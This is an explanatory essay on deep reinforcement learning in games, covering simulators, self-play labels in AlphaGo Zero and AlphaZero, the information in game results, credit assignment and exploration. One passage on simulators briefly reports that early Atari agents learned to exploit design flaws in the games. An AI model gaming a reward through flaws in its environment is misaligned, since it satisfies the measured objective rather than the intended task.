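# Deep Reinforcement Learning, Simulated Environments and the Argument from Games

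## Reinforcement learning, simulators and the claims made about games

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its best-known successes came in games, including Atari video games, Go and StarCraft. Games suit the method because a computer can play them endlessly and score every result itself. Some researchers think games provide practically unlimited training data, and expect the method to master any game people can play, given enough computing power. Others, and sometimes the same researchers, doubt that success at a game has much bearing on problems outside it.

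### A game with five matches

A simple game with five matches shows how reinforcement learning works. Two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. The program that learns the game is the *agent*. Its *environment* is whatever it acts on, here the pile and the opponent. On each turn the agent observes a *state*, here the number of matches left, and chooses an *action*, which is to take one match or two. The environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that measures success, such as 1 for taking the last match and 0 for everything else. Since one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, this is a *two-player zero-sum game*, like chess and Go.

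A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. "Always take one match" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin. The *value* of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from there, and it depends on the policy. Suppose the opponent picks at random among the legal moves. An agent that also picks at random wins from five matches nine times in sixteen, so the opening state has a value of about 0.56. A better agent takes two matches, which leaves three. The opponent must then leave one or two, and the agent takes whatever remains and wins, so under this policy the opening state has a value of 1.

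Most games pay out late, so the agent has to add up rewards over time. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the *discounted return* from step t as

R(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ·r(T)

where r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the step at which the game ends, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a win on the agent's second turn is worth 0.9 as seen from its first turn, and a win on its third turn 0.81. With γ = 1 delay costs nothing, which is the natural choice for board games. Value, put exactly, is the expected return.

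At the start the agent has no information about which moves are good. It can keep a table with one entry for each pairing of state and action, nine in all (with one match left there is only one legal move), and record in each entry the average return that followed. It usually picks the action with the higher average but occasionally tries the other, because one unlucky early game might otherwise steer it away from a good move permanently. After enough games the table shows a higher average for taking two matches from five, although no teacher has pointed out the move. In supervised learning, each training example comes with a *label*, the target answer, which people often have to supply. The matches player starts with only the results of its games, though a computer can turn those results into labels too.

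Large games have too many states for a table to hold an entry for each. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, puts the number at about 10²⁰ for backgammon and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. A neural network therefore replaces the table. It receives the state as a list of numbers (the pieces on each point of the board, or the pixels of a screen), passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and outputs an estimate of value or a probability for each action. The word "deep" refers to networks with many layers. Training adjusts the weights, which all states share, so training on one position also changes the estimates for similar positions that the agent has never encountered.

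### What a simulator allows

A *simulator* is an environment that runs as software. One advantage over a physical environment is that it can run faster. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented a program that connects learning agents to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The games normally run at 60 frames a second, but the simulator can produce up to 6,000, so 100 minutes of play can take one minute. In physical environments, a robot arm can move only as fast as its motors and gravity allow, and a hospital may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked.

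Software is also easy to copy. *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (Carter, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020) describes how the AI company DeepMind runs one game on each processor core and lets a single agent learn from thousands of games at once. DeepMind can tolerate stutters in a game because only the total number of updates matters. By contrast, a second robot costs about as much as the first, and a hospital's patients cannot be duplicated.

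A simulator also makes it easy to return to an earlier state. A reset command returns an Atari game to its start, whereas someone has to rebuild the tower of blocks that a robot has knocked over. The Atari simulator can also save the complete state of a game partway through and restore it later, so an agent can try one action, return to the same position and try another. Bellemare and colleagues tested a search program that tried out moves in the simulator before choosing each one. It scored 290,700 points in *Asterix*, against 987 for their best learning agent, and needed about 15 seconds per move.

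Backgammon players exploit the same possibility in a "rollout", in which a computer plays one position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares how the candidate moves fared. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", a bold advance of a single checker. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports that a rollout analysis published in 1992 showed the play to be inferior, and that it virtually disappeared from tournaments. A doctor cannot treat one patient twice from the same starting point, so medical trials have to compare groups of similar patients.

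An agent in a simulator can also fail without causing harm, which matters because learning by trial and error begins with many errors. The Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues chose all its actions at random at first, and the random share fell to a tenth over the first million frames. A robot that moved like that would damage itself or injure somebody nearby, and a hospital could not begin by prescribing drugs at random.

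Games have another advantage, which is that software can reproduce a game such as chess exactly, whereas it can only approximate a robot. A *world model*, a neural network that predicts what an environment will do next and can serve as a learned simulator, is also only an approximation. But because simulated experience is easy to generate, researchers can get by with poor *sample efficiency*, meaning that their learners need a great deal of experience to reach a given level of skill. Exact repetition can also teach the wrong thing. Mnih and colleagues mention earlier Atari programs that used the reset command to train on identical sequences and learned to exploit design flaws in several of the games.

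### Mastering a game and solving it

*Mastering* a game means playing it better than the best humans, while *solving* it means proving what perfect play achieves. The argument about leaving three matches solves the little game above by showing that the first player can always win.

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explained that a computer could in principle choose its moves by following every line of play to its end and working backwards from the results. But with about 30 legal moves in a typical position and about 40 moves a side in a typical game, there are some 10¹²⁰ lines to follow. Shannon wrote that the first move would take over 10⁹⁰ years at one line per microsecond, which was conservative, since his figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. He therefore aimed instead for a skilful game, comparable to that of a good human player.

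A program can master a game without solving it, because mastery is measured against human players and a master can still make mistakes. The checkers program Chinook won the man–machine world title in 1994, but its developer Jonathan Schaeffer and his team did not prove until 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, as Plaat recounts.

### Why researchers chose games

Shannon conceded that a chess machine was "perhaps of no practical importance". He wanted it as a way into other problems, such as building machines to route telephone calls, design circuits or translate between languages. He thought chess was a good place to start because its moves and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, playing it well is generally thought to require thinking, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. His design did not learn. It looked a few moves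 ahead and scored the resulting positions with a handwritten formula that gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on.

Arthur Samuel, who started a checkers program in 1949, had it adjust the weights in such a formula using the results of its own search. By 1965 games were well enough established in the field that the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the fruit fly of artificial intelligence. Geneticists study fruit flies because they breed quickly and may reveal something general, rather than for their own sake, and Plaat explains the appeal of chess in the same way.

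Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, successfully combined a neural network with reinforcement learning. It learned by *self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. In TD-Gammon, one network chose the moves for both sides. After each move, the training algorithm shifted the network's estimate of the outcome towards the estimate one move later, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. A network that started with random weights and a bare description of the board reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. This matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games using handmade features, such as the strength of a blockade. When Tesauro added those features to the self-taught network, it played almost as well as the best humans. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie,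 a former world champion, by a single point. Mnih and colleagues later called its play superhuman, which goes slightly further than that result supports, although Robertie thought the program would be the favourite in a long session because it never tired.

Attempts to apply the same method to chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers came to believe that it worked only in backgammon. Tesauro had already suggested two reasons why backgammon might suit the method. Dice push the players into varied positions, so self-play does not stay within a small part of the game. They also make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next, which is easier for a network to learn than the abrupt wins and losses of chess.

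Researchers returned to the idea with video games. Bellemare and colleagues wanted tests that were varied, that posed interesting problems, and that someone else had designed, so that researchers could not tailor them to their own methods. The Atari 2600, with more than 500 games, met all three conditions. Their own learning agents relied mostly on handmade descriptions of the screen and did better than simple baselines, such as random play, in 40 of 55 games. A year later Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the handmade descriptions with a deep network that took in the screen pixels. They used changes in the score as reward and kept the same network design and training settings for all seven games they tested. After training on 10 million frames, the agent beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

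An expanded study followed in the journal *Nature* in 2015. It used a scale, described in Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, on which random play scored 0 per cent and a professional games tester scored 100. A score above 100 therefore meant playing better than one professional, which is some way short of mastery. Later programs such as AlphaZero, for board games, and OpenAI Five, for the video game Dota 2, were built to compete with the best players in the world.

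### The three claims

The arguments that grew out of this history come down to three claims:

- The claim about labels is that a game running as software supplies practically unlimited training examples, each with a label that the computer works out from the result.
- The claim about compute is that, given such a supply and enough computation, deep reinforcement learning will master any game people can play.
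- The doubt about transfer is that progress made in this way may not carry over to real problems.

The doubt about transfer is compatible with the claims about labels and compute, because those claims concern environments that a computer can run and score, while the doubt concerns everything else. Tesauro held both views in one article. He wrote that a program can generate "a potentially unlimited amount of training experience" within a simulated game, and he was cautious about other fields because they might lack this advantage. In a financial market, he wrote, a program might have only a fixed stock of historical data, and a robot would also have to learn how its commands move physical things.

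François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, made the claim about compute but added a harsher verdict, that another victory in a game taught researchers nothing new. In remarks that VentureBeat reprinted in January 2022, he said researchers had known for some time that a program can certainly reach a superhuman level at any given game, provided its developers can generate a dense enough sample of training situations and feed it to a sufficiently expressive network. Even unlimited play may not cover the situations that matter, so a person could accept the claim about labels and still reject the claim about compute.

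The strength of the doubt depends on what is supposed to transfer. *Transfer* means using in one setting something learned in another, which may be the trained policy, the training method or the engineering knowledge behind it. VentureBeat observed that an expert StarCraft II program would be useless at another game with similar mechanics. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had told the same outlet in 2018 that games were a convenient proving ground for algorithms meant for the real world. They can both be right, because VentureBeat's point is about policies and Hassabis's is about methods.

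For work beyond games, Tesauro recommended starting with problems where software can simulate most or all of the environment, such as planning a robot's route. On that view, the barrier is partly an engineering problem. People can overcome it wherever they can build a good enough simulator of a real task and give it a *verifiable reward*, meaning one that a program computes by checking the answer, as a test suite does for code.

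## How the result of a game becomes labelled data

To train a network that recognises cats, somebody has to look at thousands of photographs and label each one according to whether it contains a cat. Games can be labelled without a person. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 board, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. A short program can score the final position and identify the winner, so every finished game comes with a label. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) called this a "theoretically unlimited supply" of training data.

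The rules must be ones a machine can apply. Human Go players stop once they agree on who owns which territory, and the usual scoring methods give no definite answer if a game ends while the borders are still open. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore scored their training games by the stricter Tromp–Taylor rules. For chess, the same DeepMind group later declared a draw whenever a training game passed a maximum length. Once developers have made such decisions, each new label takes only computation.

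### From self-play to training examples

DeepMind's October 2017 Go paper introduced a program called AlphaGo Zero. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had started by imitating human experts. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and learned only from games against itself.

Its network takes in a board position, s, and has two outputs. One is a list, p, of the probabilities of each possible move. The other is a number, v, which predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

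AlphaGo Zero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search* before each move, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search examines possible continuations in 1,600 short simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in total. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that have led to good values and moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that value to the running average of every move along the line. As the search continues, more of the simulations follow good moves. At the end, the share of simulations that began with each move gives a second list of probabilities, π (pi). If 1,120 of the 1,600 began with the same move, its entry in π is 0.7.

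The program draws its move from π, then searches again for the other side, and continues until both sides pass, one side resigns or the game reaches 722 moves. It then scores the game. For every position in the game, it stores the position s, the search probabilities π and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that π is ready as soon as the search ends, whereas z is known only when the game ends and is then assigned to all its positions at once.

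Meanwhile, other processors train the network. At each step they draw 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjust the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. Suppose the network outputs v = 0.2. The error is 0.64 if the player to move wins and 1.44 if that player loses. No prediction can match both results, but if the player to move wins 60 per cent of games from similar positions, the average error is smallest when v equals the average result, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The network therefore learns roughly how likely the player is to win, although each training label records only a win or a loss.

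The term −πᵀ log p compares the two lists of probabilities. It multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's, adds up the products and reverses the sign. If a position has three legal moves, and the search gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the network gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the term is about 0.89. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.80 if the network gave the same probabilities as the search, so training moves the network's initial probabilities towards those produced by the search.

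In the last term, θ (theta) stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. This *regularisation* penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual examples.

After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55 per cent of them, it replaced that network in generating games. A better network strengthens the search, which then produces better labels for the next network.

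The loss compares the result z only with v, so z affects the choice of moves indirectly. Results improve the predictions of v, better predictions guide the search to better moves, and those moves become the labels for p. Silver and colleagues found that search made the final program much stronger. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it just played the move to which the network gave the highest probability. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

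AlphaZero, which followed in December 2017, applied almost the same procedure to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that draws were given a result of 0 and that the newest network generated the games without a qualifying match. AlphaGo Zero had got eight labelled examples from each Go position by rotating and reflecting the board, which does not change what the position means. AlphaZero dropped this method because it does not work in chess, where pawns only move forwards.

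### Games, hours and processors

The two papers give the following figures for self-play training.

| Program and game | Games of self-play | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go, first run | 4.9 million | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go, larger network | 29 million | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours |

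AlphaGo Zero's network trained on 64 GPUs, the graphics chips that most neural networks run on. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's own TPU chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network, which is how it finished 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the version Silver, Hubert and colleagues published in the journal *Science* a year later, gives 16 training chips and 13 days for Go, but the same times for chess and shogi as the earlier version.

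AlphaGo's human examples came from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on an internet server. At the rate in the table, AlphaZero played that many games of Go in about 16 minutes. Self-play also produced very strong players. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. In the *Science* tests, AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, and lost six.

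### Two hundred positions with one result

A game of 200 moves yields 200 labelled positions. If Black wins, the 100 positions with Black to move get the label +1 and the 100 with White to move get −1, but all of these labels record the same result. Consecutive positions are also nearly alike, differing only by one stone and whatever it captured, so the game does not provide 200 independent examples.

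DeepMind ran into this problem with the first AlphaGo. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained a network to predict the winner from every position in their collection of human games. It memorised the outcomes of particular games, so its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

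To reduce this memorising, they had a computer play more than 30 million new games and kept one position from each. For every game, they picked a move number at random and let a network that imitated humans play up to that point. They then made one completely random move, recorded the position, and had their strongest network finish the game to get the result. The error became 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing, so the memorising had almost stopped. This method discards 199 of the 200 positions in a 200-move game, which only makes sense if playing a game takes very little computation.

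AlphaGo Zero went back to using all the positions in a game. In its three-day run it sampled about 1.4 billion positions, nearly 300 for every game played, so it used each result many times. It drew them from the latest 500,000 games, a pool that changed as new games were played. When the same researchers trained a comparison network on the human games, they avoided memorisation partly by cutting the weight of the (z − v)² term to a hundredth. They gave the term full weight in self-play, probably because the program kept producing new games.

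The search probabilities have less of this weakness, because each position gets its own search. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, note that AlphaZero produces a new policy target at every position but only one independent value target per game. They got more results by starting games from positions partway through, because such games end sooner. In the board game Connect Four, their program finished over 323 games per learning step, compared with 147 for AlphaZero. They suggest that the larger number of results may be one reason their program predicted results more accurately.

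A finished game can also provide more labels than just the winner. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo to predict the final margin and the final owner of each point on the board, as well as the winner. If a player loses because of a misjudged corner, the ownership labels directly correct the network's predictions for that corner, while the result alone doesn't identify which part of the board caused the loss. When Wu removed these extra labels, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. The computer can derive them from the final board with as little computation as it needs to find the winner, but a person had to know that ownership matters in Go.

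### The policy gradient

There is another way to learn from results, which requires neither a search nor a target for each move. The first AlphaGo used this method, the *policy gradient*, to improve a network that had learned to imitate human players. The network plays a batch of n games to the end, and then the weights change by

Δθ = (α/n) · Σ (z − v(s)) · ∇ log p(a|s)

where the sum, Σ, runs over every move the network made in those games. In this formula a is the move it chose in position s, and p(a|s) is the probability it had given to that move. The expression ∇ log p(a|s) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest, and α (alpha) sets the size of the step. The factor z − v(s) is the actual result minus the expected one. If the game went better than expected, the factor is positive and the move becomes more likely in future. After a disappointing game it is negative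 and the move becomes less likely.

In the game with five matches, when both players move at random, the opening player wins nine games in sixteen. Counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, the expected result v is 0.125. A player who opens by taking two matches wins three games in four, an average of 0.5, so the factor z − v averages +0.375. A player who opens by taking one wins three in eight, an average of −0.25, so the factor averages −0.375. Over many games, taking two therefore becomes more likely and taking one less likely.

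A single game can still change the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the agent takes two matches and leaves three, which is the winning move. The opponent takes one, and the agent, with two left, takes only one and loses. The policy gradient then makes both of the agent's moves less likely, although only the second was a mistake. Subtracting v reduces how much the changes vary from game to game without altering their average direction. AlphaGo's developers first trained without subtracting v, then used their value network to estimate it, and saw a small improvement.

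In this method the result weights the agent's own moves, and no example has a target answer as a labelled photograph does. After 10,000 batches of 128 games, which took a day on 50 GPUs, the network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the network it had started from, which was trained to imitate human moves. Without searching ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 per cent against Pachi.

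### Why the data improves with the player

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) notes that in self-play "the available data improves automatically as the agent gets better", whereas a collection of labelled photographs stays the same however good the classifier becomes. OpenAI had just trained an agent to play one-on-one matches in the video game Dota 2. In early July 2017 the agent barely won its first game against a semi-professional tester, and by 11 August it had beaten several of the best professionals. OpenAI credited this improvement partly to self-play, but also to new features, better algorithms, more computation and small amounts of "coaching" by its staff.

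AlphaGo Zero's developers made a cleaner comparison by training one copy of the same network design on human games and another by self-play. The copy trained on human games was stronger at first and remained better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Sample games show how the self-play data changed during training. After three hours, both sides were greedily capturing stones, as beginners do. After 70 hours, they were fighting several battles at once in a balanced game that ended with a half-point win.

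The label for a position can change as the players improve. In Go, a position where White has just captured a large group may be a win for White when beginners play on from it, but a loss when experts do, because they know what White gave up elsewhere on the board to make the capture. Old results therefore go out of date, which is a reason to train on recent games and discard the rest.

Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. When a beginner plays a champion, the result is nearly always −1 whatever the beginner tries. The network soon predicts this, so z − v is close to zero and there is little to learn from. If the chance of winning is w, the variance of the result (its average squared distance from the mean) is 4w(1 − w), which is 1 for an even match and 0.04 for a player who wins one game in a hundred. Playing a copy of itself keeps the agent's matches roughly even at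 every stage. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, told Quanta Magazine that when an agent discovers something, "your opponent immediately uses it against you". The agent therefore meets a *curriculum*, a series of tasks of rising difficulty, that nobody had to design.

A few hours before one of OpenAI's matches, its latest agent was losing a lot of health at the start of each game, and the staff considered going back to an older version. They then noticed that the agent was baiting its opponent into attacking too aggressively. The trick worked against copies of the agent, and with further self-play the agent learned to counter it.

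An agent that plays only against its newest copy may learn to beat one particular style. To avoid this, AlphaGo played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself during its policy-gradient training, and its developers added a new version to the pool of opponents after every 500 batches.

### How far the word "labelled" fits

The label a position gets from the result of a game depends on the players as well as the position, unlike the label "cat" on a photograph, which is correct whoever is looking at it. In the careless game with matches above, the opponent had to move with three matches left, a position that is lost against good play. The program would still record it as a win for the opponent, because the agent blundered afterwards. Averaging over many games removes the luck, but the average still describes how these players do from that position. AlphaGo's developers acknowledged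 that they would have liked to know the value of each position under perfect play, but settled for its value when their own strongest network played both sides.

Connect Four is small enough for a conventional solving program to work out the true values of positions. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) trained AlphaZero agents of various sizes and compared their predictions with these values. Larger networks made more accurate predictions, even though they too had learned only from self-play. Training on labels that depend on the players can therefore still bring a network's predictions closer to the true values, at least in a game this small.

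A few labels are wrong. To save time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that looked clearly lost and recorded them as losses. As a check, its developers let a tenth of the games continue to the end, and they set the resignation threshold so that the program could have won fewer than 5 per cent of the games it resigned.

The labels also cover only the positions that come up in play. AlphaGo Zero's longest run produced about six billion positions, if its games averaged 200 moves, out of some 10¹⁷⁰ in Go. Neumann and Gros found that coverage is very uneven. In their agents' games, a position's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the thousandth most common position appeared about a thousandth as often as the most common one. In Connect Four, the networks' predictions got worse as positions became rarer, which was surprising because rare positions tended to come late in the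 game, when a program that solves the game needed far less time to find the answer.

OpenAI's Dota agent had gaps of this kind. A professional known as Pajkatt beat it by buying a magic wand unusually early, because the agent had never played against anyone who had done so. OpenAI then added the purchase to the options allowed in training. At a public event that week, players took on the agent in more than 1,000 games, and some won by luring dozens of computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map while the agent's tower fell. The agent had hardly ever encountered that situation in training, even though every training match had produced a result.

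Developers can steer self-play toward less familiar positions. AlphaGo Zero chose its first 30 moves with some randomness and added noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search. But its games still began from the empty board, as did AlphaZero's games of Go, and *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) gives this as a reason long games take so much computation to learn. The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) starts half its games after zero to eight random moves. The other half start from an archive of earlier positions, chosen mainly because the search there had sharply corrected the network's prediction, and the program then plays a promising move it didn't play the first time. The rules of chess determine the result of a game from any legal position, so these extra labels need no human work either, but somebody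 has to decide which positions are worth starting from.

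## Why learning takes so much simulated play

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go in its first three days of training. A person who played 30 games a day for 80 years would finish fewer than 900,000. The program needed so many games partly because the result of a game contains very little information, and partly because it does not identify the moves that caused it. Some games are even harder to learn because an untrained agent may play them for weeks without earning any reward.

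### The information in a result

Information theory measures information in *bits*, and the outcome of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. If an agent wins with probability p, the result of a game is worth on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, and no learner can extract more than that from it. The formula averages two cases. An agent that wins one game in a hundred gains 6.6 bits from a win, because wins are so surprising, but only 0.0145 bits from a loss. Since 99 results in 100 are losses, the average is about 0.08 bits.

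| Chance of winning | Bits per result | Games needed to match one even game |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |

Self-play keeps the two sides roughly even, so each result gives close to the maximum of one bit of information. When one side has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the result still gives 0.97 bits.

Each game's result provides only one bit of information. The results of all 29 million games in AlphaGo Zero's longest run would fit into 3.6 megabytes, about the size of a phone photo. The search supplied more training labels, but only the game results tied the system's value estimates to winning.

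Comparing two ways of training language models shows how small this supply is. In *pretraining*, a model predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) of an existing text and then sees the right answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes a long answer of its own, and a program marks the whole answer right or wrong. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. The mark on a 10,000-token answer provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, and some tasks take a million tokens. On these figures, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning.

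Seeing the right answer provides more information than being told whether a guess was right, and the gap is widest for an untrained model. If the model must pick the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000, and each token is equally likely to be right, seeing the answer provides 16.6 bits, while feedback on a random guess provides 0.00018 bits on average.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less. Giving marks for partial success could raise the limit for reinforcement learning. Some bits are also more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment is of little use, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always helps with the task.

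That difference in value is the main argument of *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which tries to explain why reinforcement learning often improves language models within a few hundred steps. It suggests, in what it labels speculation, that the few bits all concern the task, whereas most of what pretraining teaches does not. They are enough because pretraining has already brought the model close to success. But an agent that starts from random weights in Atari or Go has to learn everything from its rewards, including how to interpret the screen or board.

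### Finding the moves that mattered

A game of Go may last 200 moves, but its result gives the agent at most one bit of information about all of them. Working out which moves led to the win or loss is called *credit assignment*. Suppose one opening move wins 51 per cent of games and another wins 50 per cent, and the agent tries each of them N times. The difference between the two measured win rates varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(0.5/N). For the true difference of 0.01 to be twice that standard deviation, N has to be 20,000, so the agent needs 40,000 games to compare two moves in one position. If the worse move lowers the win rate by 10 percentage points instead, 400 games are enough. The agent therefore stops making large mistakes early in training but needs far more games to learn small improvements.

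Agents reduce the problem by learning values. Because TD-Gammon learned from its own next estimate, a bad move could count against it as soon as its chances dropped. DeepMind's Atari agent, known as DQN (deep Q-network), applied the same idea to actions. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s, and training moves that estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward that follows, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The agent does not have to wait for the end of the game, but it is learning from its own guesses, which are worthless at first. Accurate values have to spread backwards from the rewards.

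Carrying value back to earlier decisions takes time when rewards are far apart. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) gives counts for two Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an explorer climbs ladders and ropes and dodges skulls, the first key takes about 70 decisions to reach. In *Private Eye*, a detective game, a gun that is an important early item takes about 600. If an agent goes over a successful attempt in the order of play, the formula above carries the key's value back by one decision per pass, so it takes about 70 passes to reach the first decision. Many agents add up the actual rewards of the next n steps and use an estimate only for what follows. With n = 10, about seven passes are enough, but the targets are noisier because they depend on everything that happened in those ten steps.

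Discounting also shrinks distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 70 decisions away counts for about half its size, and one 600 decisions away counts for a quarter of 1 per cent, which is easily lost among the network's errors. Raising γ to 0.997 increases the latter to 16 per cent.

Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, shortens the chain instead. It identifies features of the game that change slowly during play, such as which part of a building the explorer is in, and trains skills that push each feature up or down. The agent can then choose "go right and down the ladder" as one decision, so it reaches the key in a handful of decisions rather than 70. A version that used these skills only to explore, without learning how valuable each one was, scored lower overall. On ten Atari games that researchers consider especially hard, Wayfarer's median score after 200 million frames was 69 per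 cent of the human level. That matched a leading rival that learned from several copies of the game at once, but 200 million frames is 39 days of continuous play for each game.

### Finding a reward at all

An agent can assign credit only after it has earned some reward, and *exploration*, trying actions to find out where they lead, may take a very long time. Suppose a game offers n two-way choices and rewards only one sequence. Random play finds that sequence once in 2ⁿ attempts on average. At the 1,360 games a second that AlphaZero played in chess, that would take about 13 minutes for n = 20 (1,048,576 attempts) and about 26 years for n = 40 (1.1 trillion attempts). Extra processors barely help, because a thousand times as many would allow for only ten more choices in the same time.

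Until the first success, all attempts end the same way, and for n = 20 the result of an attempt provides only 0.00002 bits of information on average. The difficulty comes from the reward rather than the length of the game. If the game ended at the first wrong choice and showed the agent its mistake, the agent would learn one correct choice from each failure and would always succeed within 21 attempts.

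Real games are more forgiving than this example because many sequences of moves lead to the same place. But the Atari joystick offers 18 actions, and random ones rarely get the explorer in *Montezuma's Revenge* past the ladders and skulls to the key. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argued in *First return, then explore* that earlier agents failed for two reasons. The agents lost track of promising places they had reached, and they kept taking random actions on the way back, so they often died before arriving.

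The program Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has visited. It shrinks each screen image to a coarse picture and treats images whose coarse pictures look alike as one place. It repeatedly picks a place from the archive, restores the simulator's saved state, takes random actions from there and records anything new. In the example with 40 choices, a program that could save its position after each choice would not have to get the earlier ones right by luck again.

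This search produces a list of actions that works only if the game unfolds exactly the same way each time, so Go-Explore then trains a network on the best lists, with random disturbances added to the game. The agent begins near the end of a recorded run, where the reward is only a few steps away, and starts further back as it improves.

The trained network averaged 43,791 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human player. In *Pitfall!*, where earlier agents had scored nothing under the same test conditions, it averaged 6,954 against a human average of 6,463. When the researchers used a little human knowledge about what mattered in *Montezuma's Revenge*, describing places by room, position and keys held instead of a coarse picture, the score there rose about 40-fold to 1.7 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

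Go-Explore also solved a simulated robotics task in which an arm had to put an object on a particular one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, found no rewards there in a billion frames. Go-Explore found successful movements for all four shelves, and the networks trained on them succeeded in 99 per cent of trials. It returned to earlier positions by restoring the simulator's state, which nobody can do with a physical arm. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that travels back by using a learned policy. Exploration without saved states remains hard, however, as Wayfarer showed six years later when it failed to achieve a positive score in *Pitfall!*.

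### How much play Atari agents need

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, collected early figures on how much play agents needed to learn Atari games. Rainbow, the best agent of the time, needed 18 million frames of each game, or 83 hours of play, for its median score across 57 games to match the human level. An earlier agent had needed 70 million frames, and the 2015 version of DQN had not reached that level after 200 million. Irpan, who worked on robot learning, noted that most people pick up an Atari game within a few minutes. He accepted that this inefficiency hardly matters in games, where experience is easy to generate, but thought it did matter in most practical settings.

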